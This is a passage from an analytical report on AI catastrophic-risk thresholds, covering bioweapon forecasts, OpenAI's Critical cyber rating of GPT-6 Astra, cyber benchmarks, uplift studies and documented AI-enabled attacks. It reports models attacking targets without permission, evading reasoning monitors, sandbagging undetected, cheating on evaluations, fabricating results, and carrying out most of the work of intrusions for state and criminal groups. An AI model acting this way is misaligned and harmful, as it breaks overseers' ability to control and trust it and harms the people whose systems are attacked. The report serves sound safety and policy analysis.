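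Nothing in the policy literature suggests that such a tool exists. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a Nuclear Threat Initiative review, describes "steady, incremental progress" in AI tools for biology up to spring 2026. A design is also unproven until someone makes and tests it, which is easier for people who already have training and a laboratory.

General-purpose models may weaken that protection. Teran notes that coding agents have made computational biology easier to take up. SecureBio asked GPT-5.6 Sol to reproduce biological AI tools from the scientific papers describing them, and the model's versions averaged 82 per cent of the originals' performance. In separate protein-design tasks, it did better than any other model on each task it attempted, though it refused the highest-level planning. Governments that restrict access to a specialised tool will therefore also have to consider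 whether general-purpose models can rebuild it.

### What forecasters expect

No one has ever caused an epidemic with the help of AI, so there are no past cases from which to calculate the risk, and researchers have asked experts to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). The respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities.

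| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards on models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio ran the comparison, they found that o3 had already matched them by April 2025.

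The experts' 1.5 per cent figure is a conditional forecast, so it does not show that they now put the risk at that level. Such a forecast reflects everything the forecaster would infer from the condition being met. Someone who heard that AI had matched the virologists years early might raise the estimate partly because AI in general was advancing faster than expected. The forecasters also had to judge the test's significance before anyone knew how little a high-scoring AI might help a novice in a laboratory.

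A later survey supports this caution. Months after o3 had matched the virologists, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 77 people in connection with the Active Site trial. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, even though the event was defined slightly more broadly and could also qualify by causing $1 trillion in damage.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the group's median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The forecasters also said what their estimates would be if a repeat of the trial had different results. The median was 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, and 1.3 per cent if half of the novices with AI succeeded. The fivefold gain in the first case only about doubled the estimated risk,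 which fits the reasoning above, since an attacker with better skills still faces all the other conditions.

The estimates behind these medians varied widely. In the first round of that survey, the middle half ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a two-hundredfold range. For an outbreak that killed exactly 100,000 people, this range would imply between 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. The forecasts also include accidents, such as a laboratory leak, so they overstate the risk of deliberate attack.

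Righetti's narrower scenario leaves out accidents. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed it and gave somewhat lower figures than Righetti's. In their estimates, the yearly chance rises from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 8,000. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's own estimates, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. Righetti's range for the AI scenario is 0.15 to 13 per cent.

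The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems, and less often from deliberate weaponisation. But that threshold is very low for this subject, and deliberate weaponisation could still be a leading cause of disasters that kill a million people.

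### The argument from past attacks

Sceptics first point out that biological terrorism has been rare. Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019, five of them from the anthrax letters. Aum Shinrikyo killed people with a chemical weapon, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone, even though it had money, trained scientists and several years to work on them.

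For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and identified nine factors that keep biological attacks rare. Olvera concludes that biological weapons are difficult to make and that AI may change this less in the near term than many people assume. On this view, a model that supplies knowledge removes an obstacle, but not the main one. Few people want to cause an epidemic in any case, and a group that wants to kill a hundred people can do so by conventional means.

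This is a strong argument against expecting frequent attacks, but a much weaker argument against expecting rare ones. If the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic were 0.15 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 50 years would be about 93 per cent. If it were 1 per cent, the chance would still be about 60 per cent. Fifty years without a deliberate epidemic therefore does little to distinguish Righetti's baseline from the AI scenario, although the yearly chance is about seven times higher in the AI scenario.

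The difficulty may also partly explain why so few people try. People who expect to fail have little reason to start, and some might reconsider if they thought a model could guide them. But nobody has measured this effect, and Righetti's scenario assumes that willingness doubles among people without a biology PhD.

Aum's failure gives some support to both sides. The group had money and members with degrees, and these were not enough, which is evidence against the idea that a chatbot's explanations would be enough. But a model that could find the mistakes in someone's work would offer more than explanations, and the leading models now do better than most virologists on written questions about finding such mistakes. It remains uncertain whether this skill carries over to laboratory work.

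## Thresholds for cyberattack and the first model rated Critical

Because cyberattacks take place on computers, researchers can give a model a copy of a real system and see whether it breaks in, whereas tests can only approximate the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon. From break-in tests of this kind, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first time it had rated any model Critical. Its framework requires it to halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it released Astra two days after announcing the rating.

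### What the thresholds describe

OpenAI has two thresholds for cyberattack and Google has one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has none.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Removes limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Security during development, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
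| OpenAI: Critical | Without human help, finds and exploits zero-days "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems; or, given only a general goal, plans and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets | A halt to development until it has specified safeguards and security standards for this level |
| Google: cyber uplift level 1 | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Protection against theft; safeguards and a safety case before outside release |

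A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. A hardened system is one that its makers or owners have strengthened against attack.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what the model itself can do, whereas its biological High threshold refers to a threat actor and a baseline. Staff can therefore test for the cyber thresholds without recruiting volunteers or running a control group, which makes a clear answer easier to get. OpenAI took 25 days to move from doubt about Astra's cyber rating to a firm conclusion. In biology, it still treats Astra as High only as a precaution, more than a year after it first took that precaution with another model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that further laboratory trials could change that judgement.

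Google's threshold still depends on uplift, measured against a world without generative AI, and on an estimate of the resulting harm. If a model let criminals run ten times as many attacks of a familiar kind, it would meet OpenAI's High threshold because it removed a limit on scale, and it could meet Google's if the losses were large enough. It would not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, because the attacks would be neither new nor aimed at well-defended systems.

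The companies also differ in what they do when a model passes the threshold. Google requires safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model to outsiders, so it can keep developing a model that has passed the threshold and use it internally. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. OpenAI's Critical threshold is the only one of the three that can stop development.

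### Why cyber risk differs from biological risk

Finding a flaw is the first step both in attacking a system and in repairing it, so a developer that removed this ability from a model would also take it away from defenders. After watching Astra break into a browser and an operating system, OpenAI's experts asked it to write reports and fixes for the flaws it had used, and sent the findings to the software's maintainers.

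The harm is also usually financial, and victims can often undo part of it by restoring data from backups and repairing the software. But they can't take back stolen secrets, and an attack on a hospital or a power grid can kill people. The scenarios OpenAI used to assess Astra include disruption of critical infrastructure and an intrusion into the international financial system with "multibillion-dollar consequences". The damage from such an intrusion could fall well short of the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI's framework counts as severe.

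Defenders can use the same model as attackers, and they benefit most if they get it first. Suppose they receive a model 60 days before anyone else and it finds a flaw on the first day. If the software's developers need 20 days to write a fix and most users install it within another 30, those users are protected ten days before attackers get the model. A factory that updates its control systems once a year could remain exposed for months. Early access therefore protects software that updates itself much better than old industrial equipment.

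Google recommends the same level of protection against theft for models with cyber capabilities as for those with CBRN capabilities, between the second and third of RAND's five levels, but for different reasons. For CBRN weapons, some of which are hard to defend against, it relies on the people most likely to use them being unable to steal the model. Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might be interested in a model that helps with cyberattacks, but argues that automated defence and "social adaptation" would limit the damage after a theft, and that stricter security would hold back innovation too much.

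The extra measures Google adds to RAND's second level are meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government, so Google seems to accept some risk that a state could steal the model. That risk is easier to justify for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, since leading states already employ skilled hackers and would gain less from the model than a criminal group would. But this argument depends on defenders having a comparable model and installing fixes quickly, and Google's framework contains no evidence about how quickly they could do so.

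### From High to Critical

GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software, was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity, in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own framework by releasing the model without the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that these safeguards were needed only for a model that could also act on its own for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted it had no definitive test for this.

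Each side can cite the framework. Its list of safeguards for a High model includes protection against misalignment during large-scale internal use and does not mention autonomy. But the risk description in the next column of the same table refers to models that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

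A similar dispute over the Critical threshold followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved the High-rated GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quoted three critics. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the Critical criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported the higher rating, but said the model might not qualify because the threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels" and those used in the break-in might not have been severe enough. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

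OpenAI did not answer the question directly. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. On 7 August it confirmed that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. It later called Astra the first model it had rated Critical, which implies that it had not rated the unreleased model Critical.

The same 7 August announcement, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. This model had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. It introduced stricter controls, including isolated test environments and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent, and paused any internal work on the model until that work met them. According to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows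 release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company voluntarily told the administration that it would delay the release.

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI later explained that this pause followed the Hugging Face incident, so doubt about Astra's rating was not the only cause and may not have been a cause at all. As of 18 August, the largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra, was still on hold, as were many other projects that had not moved to the more secure systems. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

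Four days later, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical. Much of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser that lacked some of its normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Both attacks used previously unknown flaws.

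These results left room for judgement about the rating, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems and the two expert tests covered only one browser and one operating system. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in several other kinds of product, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used these gaps to argue for a High rating, but it rated Astra Critical. This is evidence that companies do not always interpret ambiguous thresholds in their own favour.

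### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model rated Critical until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. Whether the company kept this promise depends on when the rule took effect and what the company must do to end the halt.

If the rule applied only once OpenAI had confirmed the rating, it may never have required a halt, because the company announced on the same day, 1 September, that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the law, says that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. By that standard, the rule took effect earlier, on 7 August.

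At that point, OpenAI paused only the development work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. This is consistent with the rule only if the company had already specified the necessary standards by 7 August, when it announced the stricter controls. The wording allows this because it requires OpenAI only to specify the standards, while a separate rule requires adequate safeguards to be in place during development. But if specifying the standards is enough to end a halt, the halt could last less than a day.

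The 2025 framework does not contain the missing standards either. Its appendix gives examples of safeguards for High models and lists the security practices those models require, but has no equivalent for Critical models. OpenAI had expected to update the framework by this point, but rated and released Astra under the existing thresholds.

OpenAI's announcement of 1 September comes closest to a public Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or attacking such systems from start to finish. The safeguards also had to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took without permission. These aims are reasonable, but an outsider cannot tell from them how often a safeguard may fail.

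The August announcements were more specific about internal work. If monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the staff responsible, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI changed how it developed the model but did not stop developing it.

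### The published case for release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a public summary of its internal report on safeguards. The summary covers malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself, but leaves out details that could help attackers.

On misuse by malicious users, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test cyber requests written to get past a model's refusals, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test covered the model alone, without the separate systems that check requests and answers, so the full product should do better. Four outside companies tried to defeat the full set of safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. But OpenAI's own automated search found new ways to get help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

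To check whether the model itself would take harmful actions, OpenAI repeated the kind of test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, with planted targets that the model was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of trials and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations, adding that observing no failures does not establish that a model will be reliable in other settings.

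The case was weaker because Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged. Part of the protection depends on reading the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and when testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Monitors that could also see its actions did better in several tests, but they could not reliably tell when Astra was deliberately underperforming. This matters more for misalignment than for misuse, but a model that can hide its abilities could also make capability tests, and the ratings based on them, misleading.

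The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on the full internal report, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. This check is only partly independent. The leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them, although the board can reverse the leadership's decisions.

### Restricting the most dangerous functions

OpenAI released Astra to the public but restricted its most advanced cyber functions. A small group of testers received these first, and the company planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers only.

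OpenAI tested Astra on tasks that involved writing an exploit to prove that a flaw was real. The model completed 2.4 per cent of them under the restriction on ordinary access and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue access. Defenders write such exploits to decide which flaws to fix first, but attackers could also use them, so OpenAI made the model's help depend on who the user was.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some defensive work by businesses and public agencies. The safeguards could also interrupt tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI said it expected them to be more disruptive at launch than it ultimately intended. A defender who has not yet been approved may be worse off than before if attackers already have other tools.

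OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The clause could apply if a rival releases a model as capable as Astra with fewer restrictions.

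### What the critics dispute

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that "sufficiently minimize the risk" could describe the right safeguards for any dangerous capability, so it doesn't specify how strong they must be. The objection is stronger now that OpenAI has used almost the same words to justify releasing Astra, a model at its highest threshold.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the slowdown a positive sign and argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than pause for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, considered it a legitimate effort but warned that its length and rigour would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports both comments and notes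 that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public.

OpenAI replied that it had done what it promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety. The company also pointed to the "great cost and delays" that the new security standards had caused, and presented the planned rewrite as a response to risks that the old framework did not fully cover. This answers the charge that OpenAI ignored its framework, but not the charge that the framework requires too little.

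The promise to halt development may also be harder to enforce now. California requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish under its law, and in February the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking that law by departing from the *Preparedness Framework*. In May OpenAI designated the separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's requirements. The new framework repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word as its third tier for cyber offence and bars deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable. But the explicit promise to halt development is in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI describes as going beyond its legal obligations.

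### Anthropic's releases without a threshold

Anthropic faced much the same decision five months earlier. In April 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, and gave the model only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a senior product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

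Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold that required any of this. The company manages cyber risk through decisions about individual models, its usage policy and its periodic risk reports. It also has to address unsupervised cyberattacks in its compliance document for California. The policy most likely lacks a cyber threshold because it defines catastrophe narrowly, and most cyberattacks would do far less damage than it describes. That reasoning is weaker for a model that could attack many critical systems at once.

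Anthropic also did not pause when OpenAI did. In mid-August it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. In February it had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and in June it had called for a global pause instead.

The organisations with access to Mythos Preview had about two months to find and fix flaws before the public could use a comparable model. OpenAI's testers, by contrast, began using Astra's advanced functions at about the time the public received the restricted version, so their head start lasts only as long as the restrictions hold. If someone finds a reliable way round the restrictions, attackers could gain the same abilities before defenders have fixed the flaws.

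However, OpenAI's threshold gave outsiders a rule to hold it to. Calvin and Johnston could quote the definition of Critical and ask why OpenAI had not applied it, and anyone can compare the August pause with OpenAI's promise to halt. Anthropic was at least as cautious with Mythos Preview, but it had made no comparable promise about cyber capabilities, so a critic who thought it had released Fable 5 too early would have had no cyber threshold to cite.

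## Evidence that AI helps cyberattackers

OpenAI rated Astra Critical based on tests, which show what a model can do under conditions the testers choose. To learn how much that ability helps attackers in practice, researchers also study people working with AI and collect reports of real attacks. This evidence shows that current models can do attack work that required specialists until recently, and that criminals and states are using them for it. But no publicly documented misuse appears to have caused damage on the scale OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent.

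### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, a person or model has to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Testers can easily check whether an attempt succeeded and compare models with people, who have competed at such tasks for years. But each task has a known solution and tests only a few skills. A real attacker also has to decide what is worth attacking, recognise success without a flag, and avoid being caught. A low score is therefore good evidence that a model can't carry out a harder attack alone, but a high score doesn't establish that it can.

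The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses such tasks to measure how fast models are improving. Its staff estimate how long an expert would need for each task, and have timed experts on more than a third of them. They work out the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this "time horizon" was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, almost a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase in a year.

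Two models then became too capable for the test to measure their limits. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and that GPT-5.5 did almost as well. Each of these tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. The models achieved these results even though AISI capped the amount of text they could process, which lowers scores. However, six tasks are a small sample, and AISI has timed few experts on them.

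In July 2026 AISI disclosed that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model reaches the flag by a shortcut the testers left open, its score overstates the skill they meant to measure. But the ability to find unintended shortcuts is also useful to an attacker.

### Exploit benchmarks

An attacker needs to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program or input that takes advantage of it. Most benchmarks based on real software test only whether a model can write the exploit. In ExploitBench, for example, a model receives descriptions of 41 known flaws in a browser component and earns credit for each level of control it gains, up to 16, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

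Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. OpenAI did not fully rely on this score because material about the flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so the model could have remembered exploits rather than worked them out. OpenAI therefore built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in the same component that became public between June and August 2026. On this test, Astra gained full control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far less text.

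During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This is better evidence of skill than the perfect score, because the model can't have memorised a flaw that wasn't yet public. Still, results on 20 flaws in one component are weak evidence about other software, and OpenAI ran the test with the access it gives vetted defenders, which is less restricted than what ordinary users get.

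Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers a wider range of targets. In its FrontierCyber test, models must reach a security goal on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The table gives success rates for this test and two others.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber: medium | 15% | 30% |
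| FrontierCyber: hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber: elite | 0% | 0% |
| Complete multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

The difficulty labels on the FrontierCyber challenges are only a rough guide, because they are Irregular's predictions and both models did better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones. The last row may be the most informative, because Astra was far better than its predecessor at breaking in but hardly better at evasion, which matters much more when someone is watching the network.

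OpenAI's specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, has produced the largest published counts of flaws. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that researchers used the model to find 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. That is more than five times as many exploits as researchers developed with GPT-5.6 Sol in a July study.

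These figures come from research campaigns rather than a standard test, so greater effort could explain part of the increase. The Linux exploits work only for someone who already has ordinary access to the machine. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to Astra but stronger on long tasks with many steps. Neither model defeated the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's challenges.

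### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a series of steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges, one simulating a 32-step attack on a company and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI compared seven models released up to February 2026, and results improved steadily as it allowed more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. A score on a range is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, since an attacker with more money could do better with the same model.

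A later version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both ranges. It succeeded in six of ten attempts on the company network and three of ten on the industrial one. GPT-5.5 completed the company network in three of ten attempts. However, the networks are small and have no defenders, and the model starts with access to them. AISI is building versions with active defences.

In July, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A joint test by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed American models.

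In September, AISI found misaligned behaviour by Astra in simulations, where it carried out attacks on software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI's own tests with planted targets had recorded no such attempts, so Astra's good behaviour there did not carry over to AISI's simulations.

### Checking the claims about Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was much better than earlier ones at both finding and exploiting software flaws. Developers benefit commercially when people believe their models are powerful, and some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and reached a different conclusion about each skill.

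Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of exploitation ability and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others used benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum. The difference between the models became clear on newer, harder tests. Epoch AI's review is only partly independent because many of the scores in the index come from the developers' own reports.

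The evidence on whether AI helps find software flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 organisations and found that the total was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used the model to secure their software. The increase could therefore come from more searching rather than a better model.

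The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited networking program, had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems to a "more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. This suggests that older models were already good at finding flaws, but curl may also have had few left to find, in which case even a much better model would have found little.

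Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. This saves staff time, which is often the scarcest resource for a company with thousands of possible flaws to check, and it would save attackers the same time.

### Studies of people using AI

Researchers have run few uplift studies in cybersecurity. RAND ran the largest randomised trial so far, for AISI, between September 2025 and January 2026. All 157 participants attempted three chains of tasks, each representing an attack from start to finish, and half of them could use leading models of 2025 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*).

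Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant. AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain, much as it helped beginners in the Active Site trial get started on laboratory work. Unlike that trial, the RAND study left the models' safeguards on, and the models refused requests from half the participants with AI. The results may therefore understate what people could do with an unrestricted model.

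They were also soon out of date. Four weeks after the trial, RAND's researchers published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run programs on a computer by itself, using models available in April 2026. The researchers used simple instructions that required no security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. They report that Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour (participants in the trial had eight hours), at a total cost of less than $20.

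The follow-up did not test novices, so it doesn't show how many could have installed and used the tool. But the user's skill matters much less once a model can do a whole task alone. Chatbot trials measure how well people follow advice, which someone using an agent has little need to do.

A person still makes a difference on less structured work. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired 40 participants, mainly by experience, and gave an AI agent to one randomly chosen member of each pair. Everyone had eight hours to test the same simulated network.

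| | With AI | Without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems that were off limits | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The agent working alone found more weaknesses than the average participant with AI but never got past the outer part of the network. It kept working on one target, while some participants told their agents to move on. The participant with the highest score had no AI, so AI raised the typical result more than the best one. Yu and colleagues tested only one model and ran the agent alone only once, and a stronger model might not have needed human help.

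The remaining evidence is weaker. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on a contest in which 120 teams with AI agents completed challenges at a higher rate than 958 teams without them, but the teams chose whether to use AI. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a single novice for almost a year and compared the novice's results with those of 29 earlier competitors.

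### Use by states and criminals

Developers can see some real misuse because attackers leave records when they use a hosted model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that its model, Claude, did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

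Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up results, such as login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The campaign shows that a well-resourced group could delegate most of the work of an intrusion to AI. Nobody knows how many organisations the group would have broken into without Claude, so it is unclear whether it achieved more than it would have with its usual staff.

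In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most users were preparing for attacks. Sixty-nine per cent used Claude to develop malware or other tools, and only 6.5 per cent used it to move through a network they had already entered.

Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk based on the user's apparent intent and skill, the help the model could give, and the likely harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They included only accounts whose activity they could describe in detail, so the percentages may not hold for all misuse of Claude.

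By 2026 attackers were handing more of their work to AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and in most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. A Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Criminals stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work for criminals who broke into a software supplier and used it to take data from about 200 of its customers.

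Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks, but some of its cases support this better than others. The espionage group matches one that other investigators have linked to the Russian state, and the criminals were suspected affiliates of an established gang, so both might have managed serious attacks without AI. A stronger example is a lone French-speaking activist who broke into several political and media organisations and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some of which listed people's political opinions. Another group, which targeted about 50 organisations, included two undergraduates, though one of them had interned at a security company.

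Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. That is encouraging, but a developer can report only the misuse it detects. It also sees little of what attackers do with other companies' models and nothing of what they do with open-weight models on their own computers.

In November 2026 Google described what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers. The attackers' tools sacrificed stealth for speed and left obvious traces, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Whether this attack was the first depends on the definition of "fully automated". *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, classes 25 attacks since 2023 as run by AI on its own.

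The database contains 289 reported attacks in which attackers used AI or are suspected by credible sources of using it. Of these, 80 date from 2025 and 177 from the first ten and a half months of 2026. Its compilers rate the evidence of AI use as confirmed in 146 cases, strong in 110 and suspected in 33. They warn that the database counts published reports, so some of the rise may come from investigators paying more attention to AI. Only 57 of the attacks have reports from two or more independent publishers.

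### Ordinary crime and catastrophe

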